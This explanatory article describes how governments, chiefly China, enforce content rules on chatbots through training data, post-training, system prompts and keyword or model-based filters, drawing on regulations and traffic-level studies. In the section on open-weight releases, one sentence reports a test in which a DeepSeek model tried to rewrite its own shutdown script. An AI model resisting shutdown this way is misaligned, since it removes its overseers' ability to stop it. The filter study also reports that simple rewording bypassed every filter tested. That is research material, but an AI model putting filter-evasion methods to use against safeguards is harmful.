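# How state content rules are enforced on chatbots: training, system prompts and output filters

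## Where in a chatbot can a content rule be enforced?

Some governments tell the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen what an answer may not contain, and sometimes what it must affirm. A company can comply by training the model to avoid a subject, giving it written instructions, or adding separate software that intercepts the question or the answer.

China supplies most of the evidence on how this works. Its companies run chatbots under binding content rules (services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values"), and several also release the underlying models for free, so researchers can compare a chatbot with its model. Models made elsewhere also withhold political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models made in Western countries, China and Russia.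 They found refusals and omissions in models from all three, mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience.

This section uses the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" to trace where a chatbot can enforce a content rule. Troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters, as Fortune (2025) noted in an early report on DeepSeek's handling of the subject.

### Training

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Its estimates depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed.

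Pretraining comes first and takes the most data. The developer runs a huge collection of documents through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. If many of those documents describe soldiers firing on crowds in Beijing in June 1989, such an account becomes a probable continuation of the Tiananmen question. If censors removed those documents from the web before the developer collected it, other continuations become more probable. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this result "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. It can arise without anyone at the company intending it.

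A developer could also deliberately delete documents from the training data. In its published account of how it trains its models, DeepSeek lists hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement among the material it screens out before pretraining, but it does not list politics. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that the scale of the data makes it effectively impossible to exclude everything objectionable.

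A freshly pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on sample questions with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and the training program shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. To train a scoring model for R1, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The same procedure can be used for subjects other than bombs or drugs. A developer could teach a model to avoid describing the 1989 killings by labelling accounts of them unsafe, or to praise the government's handling of the protests by rewarding answers that do so.

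A trained-in rule is one that the model follows because of its weights, with no instruction or filter present. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that pretraining was never neutral, so post-training is not the thin cover over a neutral model that people often picture.

### From question to answer

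When someone types the Tiananmen question into an app, the company running the service usually places a system prompt before it, a set of instructions to the model that the user normally does not see. The prompt can contain any written instruction, including a ban on discussing 1989, or it can be almost empty. The model card in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025) gives the system prompt of DeepSeek's official app as two short lines in Chinese that state the model's name, its maker and the date, so if that version of the app dodged a political question, the system prompt was not the reason.

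Many services also search the web. The same model card gives a template that places the search results above the user's question, with instructions to draw on them and cite them. The results may include a news report on the massacre that the model would never have produced from its weights alone. If someone has filtered the results, they may include only pages that leave the massacre out.

Then the model generates its answer, one token at a time. Write $q$ for the question, $s$ for the system prompt, $r$ for the search results, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer, and $\theta$ for the weights. The probability of a whole answer is

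$$p_\theta(y \mid s, r, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid s, r, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it. The software normally uses these probabilities to pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get a frank answer on one try and an evasive one on the next.

The formula also separates the three layers at which a company can enforce a content rule. Training changes $\theta$, and a system prompt changes $s$. A filter, which is software separate from the model, changes neither. It keeps $q$ from reaching the model, discards $r$, or withholds $y$ after the model has produced some or all of it.

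Several Chinese services block the Tiananmen question at the first of these checks. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen while recording the traffic between each company's server and their own browser. All but Baidu-Chat blocked the exact question at the input, in both simplified and traditional Chinese characters, before any search or generation began, so the block did not depend on what the model would have answered.

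A filter can also remove an answer after the model has begun writing it. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) records an example from 17 November 2026, when the lab's staff asked the DeepSeek app, in Spanish, whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The app displayed 29 search results, and the model opened five pages and began to summarise them accurately. Then a one-line refusal replaced everything on the screen. This fits the mechanism DeepSeek's engineers describe, in which software compares the user's question with a list of keywords, sends a flagged conversation to a second model for review, and retracts the answer if it fails the review.

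### Refusing, omitting, falsifying, endorsing

A chatbot can fail the Tiananmen question in ways that look very different to the user. It can refuse, with an apology or an error message. It can omit facts, for instance by describing the student demonstrations and stopping before the army arrives. It can state a falsehood, such as that nobody died. It can also endorse an official view by telling the user that the government acted correctly to protect stability. Such an endorsement is easy to confuse with a falsehood, but it is a verdict rather than a factual claim, and a chatbot can deliver it next to an accurate death toll. A single answer may combine several of these failures.

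Hard censorship is an open failure to answer, through a refusal, an error message or a deleted reply. Soft censorship is an answer that omits, plays down or falsifies key facts, or that repeats an official position as fact. Noels and colleagues limit soft censorship to omission and playing down, while *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also includes historical revisionism. Calling an answer censored here does not imply that anyone intended it. A model may leave out a fact because its developer suppressed it or because the training data hardly mentioned it, and Noels and colleagues concede that an outside tester often cannot tell which.

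Soft censorship is also harder to count than refusals, because an omission can only be identified against some standard of what belongs in the answer. Noels and colleagues used other models as the standard, counting an omission when a model left out something that most of the others mentioned. This method is workable, but it misses any fact that most models suppress.

Counting only refusals can miss most of a chatbot's censored answers. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that had triggered censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, running on Microsoft's servers. V3 refused 48 of them, mostly about Tiananmen, and gave another 1,296 stock answers that were favorable to China and did not accurately answer the question. Refusals therefore made up under 4 percent of the censored answers.

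A more recent test supports the same conclusion. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report. Depending on the model, between 17 and 41 percent of the answers were balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

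The form of a failure can suggest which layer caused it. Noels and colleagues assume that filters produce error messages and refusals repeated word for word across unrelated questions, while training produces refusals whose wording varies. A filter that can only block cannot write a fluent, slanted paragraph, so soft censorship usually points to the weights, the system prompt or the search results. These rules of thumb can fail, because a model can memorize a stock phrase, and Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, displays its filter's refusal as though it were an ordinary reply.

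### What a download contains

Most people use these models through a hosted service, in which the model runs on a company's servers and users reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). If a model is open-weight, anyone can also download the weights and run them on their own machines. DeepSeek offers both options. For its V3.2 model, DeepSeek (2026) lists an API under the company's terms of service and a public repository under the MIT License, which lets users copy and modify the repository's contents with few conditions.

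The repository holds the weights (671 billion numbers for V3.2) and the code needed to run them. The company's filters, search system and logs stay on its servers. The training data isn't in the repository either, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that DeepSeek has disclosed only part of how it acquired that data. The official system prompt may be public, as it was for R1-0528, but anyone who downloads the model can replace it or leave it out.

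This division makes open-weight models useful as evidence. If a tester runs the downloaded weights with no system prompt, search or filter and asks the Tiananmen question, any evasion must come from training. If the official app is more evasive than the bare weights, something on the company's servers probably accounts for the difference. The comparison can mislead, because the app may run a newer version of the model than the one in the repository, and a third company that hosts the download may add its own filters, as DeepSeek's engineers recommend. When a model's weights are secret, nobody outside the company can make the comparison, and Lin calls the boundary between weights and filters in such systems "empirically opaque".

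A rule trained into a model's weights also comes with every downloaded copy. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen has been downloaded more than three billion times and names Airbnb and Uber among its users. A copy running on an American company's machines includes the weights but not Alibaba's own filters.

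### Robustness, detectability, removability

The choice of layer matters because the layers behave differently once a rule is in place, and three tests bring out the differences.

A rule is robust if it still holds when circumstances change. A rule against discussing the Tiananmen killings may block a direct question in Chinese but miss the same question when it is asked in English, phrased indirectly, or included in a request to summarise a history book. The rule may also stop working when someone else runs the model.

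Detectability depends on who is looking, because the user, an outside researcher, the company and the regulator have very different views of the same system. A user will easily notice a deleted answer, but will notice a missing sentence only if they already knew the fact. Language also matters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that when Chinese models restrict political requests in Chinese, they deflect or help only in part more often than they refuse outright. Counting only refusals therefore understates the restriction for users who write in Chinese, the people the rules mainly concern.

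It is also easier to detect a restriction than to tell which layer enforces it. Fortune (2026) describes a test for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, compared with 14 percent of requests about freer countries. These averages don't show whether training, an instruction or a filter produced the difference.

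Where a rule is enforced affects who can remove it and how hard that is. Whoever controls the server can delete a line from a system prompt or switch off a filter, but the app's users cannot. Removing a trained-in rule means changing the model's weights, which takes computing power and skill and may damage the model's other abilities. If the model is open-weight, anyone with those resources can try.

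All three tests bear on what exactly training instils. A model that defends the Chinese government's record may have acquired a disposition that also shapes its work in situations nobody trained it for, or only a habit of answering certain questions in a certain way. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, yet answer correctly on some tries. That counts against the idea that the facts are simply missing from the weights. It doesn't settle whether the models have the broader disposition, since the weights could contain the facts and the answers could still tend to favour the government. Better evidence would come from tasks that look nothing like the training questions, such as choosing sources for a school lesson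 on modern China. If the slant turns up there too, it starts to be fair to call it a value, but if it disappears as soon as the wording changes, it is closer to a habit.

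## What do governments require, and of which layer?

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must satisfy two main documents: a regulation that lists what the service must not produce, and a technical standard with tests for the training data, the model and the filters. Together they cover both the model's weights and the software around them, which helps explain why Chinese models stay censored after someone downloads them.

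### The Interim Measures

Seven Chinese central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the regulation took effect that August. Article 4 obliges providers and users to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information". Only the last of these bans requires the content to be false, so an accurate account of the Tiananmen killings could count as harming the nation's image.

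Article 4 applies to the chatbot's output, whichever layer produces it. Other articles are more specific about where a company must act. Article 7 requires providers to take their training data from lawful sources and work to increase its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 8 requires them to give data labelers clear rules and spot-check their work.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating or transmitting it and remove it, which a filter can do. The provider must also correct the problem by measures "such as model optimization training" and report it to the authorities. The words "such as" leave some room for a correction that doesn't change the weights, but retraining is the only example in the text.

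Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator (Article 17). Inspectors can require a company to explain its models, its labelling rules and the sources of its training data, and a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be ordered to suspend the service. For services based abroad, where the CAC lacks these powers over the company, Article 20 instead requires it to arrange "technical measures", which presumably means blocking access from China.

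### The national standard, layer by layer

The tests are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published in 2025. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, as did many of the companies it covers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight restate the political and public-order bans of Article 4, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information.

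The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, though it exists to support the filing procedure. Of the percentages below, only the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate are in the main text. The others come from an appendix of reference methods. The standard's English translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete.

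| Layer | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (training data) | Illegal or unhealthy content in a sample from one data source | Over 5 percent: company may not use the source |
| Weights (training data) | Manual check of filtered data, at least 4,000 items per type of data | At least 96 percent clean |
| Weights (training data) | Automated check of at least 10 percent of all data | At least 98 percent clean |
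| Model output | Answers free of all 31 risks, at least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent |
| Model output | Refusals, at least 300 questions that call for refusal | At least 95 percent |
| Model output | Refusals, at least 300 questions that the model should answer | At most 5 percent |
| Filter | Size of the keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |

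**Training data.** The company samples each source, which can be a whole web domain, before collecting data from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sampled items contain illegal or unhealthy information, the company must drop the entire source. A foreign news site with a lot of critical reporting on China could therefore be excluded along with its weather and sports coverage. The company then screens the remaining data with keyword searches, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) and manual spot checks before training begins.

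An earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, barred companies from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 text has no such clause, so training data is no longer automatically limited to the censored web, although the 5 percent rule may exclude many of the blocked sites.

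Other drafts set more political requirements for training data. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, translated a draft companion standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, with a note that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the draft required datasets that conform to the core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture. Companies would have to select approved material for pretraining as well as remove forbidden material, which is a different and more demanding task.

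**Post-training.** During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. Suggested methods are fine-tuning on labelled safety examples and repeated testing against a bank of risky questions. At least one reviewer must approve each safety label, while for ordinary labels checking a sample is enough. After launch, the company must fix problems it finds through further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which makes routine a step that Article 14 gives as an example.

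The 90 percent pass rate matters most for the choice of layer, because a short note defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company whose model gives banned answers to 300 of 1,000 test questions fails, even if its filter would have deleted all of them. It has to get the model itself down to 100 or fewer, and the filter can catch the rest.

A company could perhaps pass the output test with a well-written system prompt. Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions system prompts, and a model that runs with one still outputs its answers directly. The company would still have to meet the separate requirements on training, so the benefit would be limited.

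The question bank for this test needs at least 2,000 questions and monthly updates. It must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the political and discrimination groups and at least 20 for each of the others. TC260 allowed providers to run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. A company that assembles its own questions can choose ones that its model handles well.

The standard tests whether a model refuses too much as well as too little. The company needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. The second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. In a sample of 300 from this set, the model may refuse no more than 15.

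Together with the output test, this gives companies a fairly clear incentive to make their models answer acceptably. A model fails for over-refusal if it dodges every question about Chinese history, and loses marks for content if its answers harm the national image. That favours soft censorship on broad subjects, with refusals kept for the most sensitive questions. This incentive is inferred from the rules, and companies may have other reasons to prefer smooth answers, but it fits the large share of stock pro-government replies that *R1dacted* found in DeepSeek's V3.

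The 2024 version listed the duty to refuse extreme questions under its requirements for the service. The 2025 standard moved it to the section on the model's output, and its test measures the model's refusal rate. A keyword filter that refuses questions in place of the model fits the 2024 version better than the 2025 standard.

**Filters.** The keyword library must contain at least 200 entries for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so a company chooses most of its 10,000 entries itself. Classification models must cover all 31 risks. The company must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter banned content. In 2024 the threshold was three banned inputs in a row or five in a day, but now the company sets and announces its own.

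Oddly, the clauses on hosted services specify an automatic check on the user's input but none on the finished answer. For models that run on a user's own device, however, the provider must include a security module that checks the output against a keyword library, keeps logs, and updates its word list whenever the device goes online. The drafters evidently considered weights that leave the company's servers, at least when the company still provides the service.

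### What the regulator checks

In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI that covered both training data and content moderation. In its notice, as translated by Wininger in *China Launches Special Campaign*, the CAC criticised companies that train on data from illegal sources, fail to remove illegal material, lack adequate content review or software to recognise a user's intent, or fail to file their models. By June the regulator had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to Jiang (2025) in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, and platforms in Zhejiang province had intercepted over 25.5 million pieces of information and user queries. It is hard to tell from these totals what any company changed inside its model.

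Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) announced four months of checks, including model registration and safety review. In July the regulator reported, in a statement Xinhua carried as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), that Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and that Zhipu had built a review model to catch users who reverse their apparent intent partway through a conversation. It also reported that DeepSeek had added anomaly checks to its data collection and that the regulator itself had removed nine open datasets from circulation. A September statement, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), credited Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie with strict vetting of their raw training data and strict limits on banned output.

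Companies report work on the data and on the filters, as the rules would lead one to expect, but this is weaker evidence of political censorship than it seems. DeepSeek's data checks are meant to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating the model, not to remove dissent. The cases in the September statement include faked disaster footage, impersonated celebrities, violent cartoons and obscene chatbot characters, but none concerns a chatbot's answer about politics. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* describes suspensions in Shanghai that followed missed assessments and output involving pornography, violence and money laundering. Either chatbots rarely fail on political content by the time a service launches, or the regulator handles those failures in private.

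### Why are published weights censored too?

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research bodies that develop the technology without offering such a service. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that the April 2023 draft had no such exemption and that adding it greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development.

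Posting weights for download doesn't look like a service in this sense. The Measures define a provider as someone who offers generation, including through an API, and people who download weights do the generating on their own machines. A lab that only published weights would seem to be outside the rules altogether. Yet the Qwen and DeepSeek models discussed above give false or slanted answers even without their makers' filters.

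The simplest explanation is that companies train one model for both purposes. DeepSeek and Alibaba run public services in China, and the weights behind those services have to pass the output test without a filter. The 2024 version already defined model output this way, so the pressure predates the current standard. Producing a freer edition for download would take extra work and gain a company little at home. For a time it might even have lost the company customers, since the 2024 version required any service built on another company's model to use one that had been through filing. That clause is also missing from the 2025 text.

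Caution could produce the same result. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out that Beijing can stop a company from publishing weights "through legal or other means". Companies therefore have reason to avoid embarrassing the government, even in activities that Article 2 exempts. The removal of the nine datasets is a small sign that the regulator can act against open releases. The effect of caution is hard to isolate, because the companies with the most to fear mostly also run large domestic services. A Chinese lab that publishes weights but offers no chatbot would be a useful test. If its models were just as evasive, the one-model explanation would be much weaker.

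Or the models may have learned the habit from their data without anyone intending it, which Ahmed and colleagues call "censorship bias". Bias from the data probably contributes, but it doesn't easily explain outright refusals, because ordinary web pages don't contain refusals to discuss their own subjects. A model might copy refusals from another model's outputs, but someone would have had to train the rule into that other model first. The data also isn't a wholly independent cause, since the standard regulates what goes into it.

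The one-model explanation therefore seems to be the main one for the big companies, though data habits also contribute. It also implies that the Article 2 exemption has little practical effect for a company with a domestic app, because the download includes any changes the company made to the model to make the app legal, even though the law may not apply to the download itself.

### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

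In July 2026 it seemed the question might soon be moot. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits at meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Analysts quoted in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) warned that regulation might soon change as Chinese models caught up with the leading American ones. Days later Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and some observers considered the matter settled.

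Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it wasn't, because the same speech also called for security and controllability. However, he doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models. Reaching many people online in China means getting past identity checks and surveillance, the most capable models can require millions of dollars of hardware, and the weights already have "some degree of political discipline" in them at release. He thinks cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. If he's right about the political discipline, trained-in rules help make open release tolerable to Beijing, and a company that published an uncensored model would put that tolerance at risk.

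ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft export controls Beijing proposed on 16 October cover 23 AI-related technologies, including language models. Overseas access through apps, websites and APIs would be exempt, and open-source releases would get automatic licences. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The stated concerns are national security and misuse, not political content. But a registration step for open releases would give officials a formal opportunity, lacking under the Interim Measures, to examine the weights themselves.

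DeepSeek's own policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so clearing a model for the app no longer clears it for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes restrictions on opening the weights of future models. A test from a week before the policy illustrates the reason for the distinction. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with filters active. The test concerned safety rather than censorship, but any rule that depends on a filter is similarly weaker when the model runs without it.

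### The American procurement order

The United States government also sets political requirements for the chatbots it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

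The order concerns outputs, so it could apply to a slant from any layer, but its disclosure terms are narrower. It directs the White House budget office to let vendors show compliance through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The office's December 2025 guidance, memorandum M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guidance, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

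The Chinese texts don't mention the system prompt, but it is one of the first things an American vendor can offer as evidence of compliance. An American vendor may also keep a partisan instruction if its users can see it, whereas disclosure doesn't make a banned answer lawful in China. The American order covers only what agencies buy, so the vendor can still sell a different version to everyone else.

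## How do filters outside the model block an answer?

Chinese rules require companies to keep keyword lists. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company's official service uses one, and calls the arrangement a "risk control system".

### DeepSeek's two-step review

If the user's question contains a listed word, software pastes the finished exchange into a long prompt and sends it to a second model, DeepSeek-V3. The prompt tells V3 to act as a content safety manager and gives it eleven numbered standards. V3 must write its analysis first, then list the standards the answer violates, or return −1 if it finds none. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

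The filter probably has two steps to save computing power. Comparing words with a list takes almost none, while running a model as large as V3 on every exchange would take a lot. Because V3 checks the whole exchange before anything is removed, a harmless conversation can remain even if the question contains a listed word. But if the question contains no listed word, V3 never checks the answer, whatever it says.

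Most of the eleven standards concern violence, discrimination, crime, privacy and bad financial or medical advice. None mentions a political subject such as the Communist Party, Taiwan or 1989, but three could still apply to political answers. Under Standard 2, answers should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which in China would include the bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Standard 5 forbids creating extreme social division and denying existing regulations. Standard 8 forbids teaching people to bypass network restrictions or reach restricted information, so it would cover many questions about the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

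The prompt doesn't specify the local policies, so V3, the reviewing model, has to infer them from its training. The filter is separate from the model that answers, but its verdict on a political answer still depends partly on the rules V3 has learned.

The keyword list could be more explicit than the standards, but DeepSeek hasn't published it and describes it only as common terms from "ethical and safety scenarios". The company's own tests show fewer unsafe answers with the system switched on, but the in-house test set covers discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, with no political category.

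### Comparing the traffic with the screen

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested how filters on five Chinese services handle political questions. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls, and put each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for 240 queries. A program typed the queries into each service's website at a human pace, with web search available. It opened a new chat for every query so that earlier questions could not affect the result. The team ran the whole set five times on each service.

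The team also decrypted its traffic with each server, because the screen often doesn't show why an answer is missing. On DeepSeek, a user who sees an apology can't tell whether a filter stopped the question, a filter stopped the answer, or the model itself declined. The traffic usually contains a signal that separates these cases. Qwen's server sent an error that named the stage, "input" or "output". DeepSeek's server marked the end of a normal answer with "stop" and the end of a blocked one with "content_filter". Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such explicit errors, so the team combined several clues, such as a pop-up suggesting a change of subject and the absence of any generated text.

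The table shows how many queries each service blocked at least once in the five runs, and the stage at which most of its blocks occurred.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Main stage, with share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output, 79% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output, 53% |
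| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input, 89% |

All five companies operate under the same national rules, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao. The table is not a ranking of frankness, because the experts chose the questions to provoke censorship and the study counted only blocks by separate software. A service whose filter blocks few queries may rely more on a model that avoids sensitive subjects by itself.

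The team did notice some of that behaviour in passing. The models wrote 57 short refusals of their own, which the team did not count as blocks. In one of five runs, Qwen's model also explained the dismissal of the former foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. The filter let both versions through to the user.

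The team ran the tests on its university network and on public networks. Checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed the same consistent input blocking. The results therefore describe the services as they work outside mainland China, and users inside the country may see more blocking.

### Input, search, output

Input filters check a query before any search or generation. Every query blocked at this stage contained a word or combination of words that was enough to trigger the block by itself, which suggests keyword matching. Keyword matching also fits the finding that Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English.

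In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but in Chinese it answered the same two in full more than half the time. Separate word lists for Chinese and English would produce that result. A filter that judged meaning should treat a question and its translation more or less alike.

Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped during the search, after announcing its search terms but before returning any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also stopped some queries after the results had arrived but before the model had written anything. Kimi did this most often, with 121 cases, or almost a third of its blocks. By then the links had reached the user's machine.

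Some of those links led to sites that are blocked in mainland China. The team listed the ten most common web domains in each service's results, 33 in all, and found that the Great Firewall blocks seven of them, including Wikipedia and The New York Times. Queries that returned these sites were not blocked unusually often at the search stage. So the check after the search probably isn't a simple list of banned sites, although the study doesn't establish what triggers it.

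Searching may also make a later block more likely. DeepSeek answered 88 percent of queries when it skipped the search, but only 22 percent when it completed one. Perhaps foreign news reports led the model to write sentences that the output filter caught. But DeepSeek determined when to search, and it may have searched mainly on questions about current politics, which were already more likely to be blocked. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, answering 95 percent of queries after a search and 80 percent without one.

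**Output.** The filter reads the answer after the model has written some or all of it. The clearest example involves the question "Who is the leader of China?", which hardly seems sensitive.

The question passed Qwen's input filter. The model then wrote that Xi Jinping is the leader and president, and that his position in the Communist Party gives him significant influence. The server sent this text to the user's machine in small pieces, as chatbots normally do. The output filter then flagged the text, and the server sent an error. The screen showed a "content security warning" about inappropriate output instead of the answer, but the network traffic still contained the correct answer.

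That answer contains nothing false and criticises no one. The most likely trigger is Xi's name. Ablove and colleagues give that explanation for DeepSeek, which blocked the same question at the output in at least four of five runs in every language. A filter that reacts to Xi's name will block praise of him, criticism of him and a plain statement of his job alike.

All five services sent text to the user's machine and then hid it or cut it off. On DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average nearly as long as normal ones, so their filters tended to act late. Kimi's filter acted earlier. Baidu-Chat always sent the complete answer and blocked it only in the browser, which displayed just the beginning, sometimes only a word or two.

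The traffic also shows that DeepSeek's published account is incomplete. The account describes a review after each exchange, but in March 2025 the service also rejected some questions before the model had produced anything and stopped others straight after the search. A review of a finished exchange can't do either, so the service probably had at least one more check than the company has described.

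### Why were output blocks so erratic?

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same queries at the input in all five runs. At the output, only 29 of 349 blocked queries met the same fate every time. (The 349 exceeds 240 because the study counted each service separately.)

An input filter that uses a fixed list gives the same result each time a prompt is repeated, because it checks the same text. The result from an output filter can change, because the model writes a new answer each time, partly at random, and only some of those answers may mention a forbidden name or event.

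A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a fresh answer to some question triggers the filter with probability $p$, independently in each run. Then

$$P(\text{blocked in all five runs}) = p^5, \qquad P(\text{blocked at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^5.$$

If the chance $p$ of a block in a single run is one half, the service will block the query at least once in five runs 97 percent of the time, and in all five runs 3 percent of the time. Five blocks out of five are more likely than not only if $p$ exceeds about 0.87. "Who is the leader of China?" has a high $p$ because almost any good answer contains Xi's name. A broad question about Chinese history can have many acceptable answers, and only some of them will contain a trigger.

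Random wording is probably only part of the explanation. A service may search the web in one run and not in the next, and a reviewer such as V3 may give different verdicts on similar text. The study can't separate these causes, but all of them affect the output stage more than the input stage.

Over five runs, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries (78 percent) at least once, but only 504 of roughly 1,200 attempts (42 percent). With ten runs, it would probably have blocked more of the queries at least once and about the same share of attempts. A user who asks a question once and gets an answer therefore learns little about whether the service censors it.

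Even the consistent filters were weak in another respect: with simple rewording, the team got past every input and output filter it tested.

### Checking early or waiting for the whole answer

Checking the question before the model responds is fast, and no part of a banned answer can leak because none has been written yet. But the filter has only the question to go on, so it will block some questions that the model would have answered harmlessly and miss ordinary questions that happen to produce a banned answer.

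A filter has the most information when it checks the complete answer. An answer might quote a dissident's accusation in its second sentence and the government's denial in its third, and a filter that checked only the first two sentences would miss the denial. But to check the complete answer, the service must either make the user wait until the model and the filter have both finished, or display the text as it arrives and sometimes delete it. DeepSeek's app does the second, which is why some of its answers vanish.

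A company could compromise by checking the answer repeatedly as the model generates it. This takes a lot of computation if the filter has to start from the beginning at each check. For example, if it checks a 640-token answer after every 32 tokens, it processes 32 tokens, then 64, then 96, and so on, for a total of 6,720. Doubling the length of the answer roughly quadruples the work.

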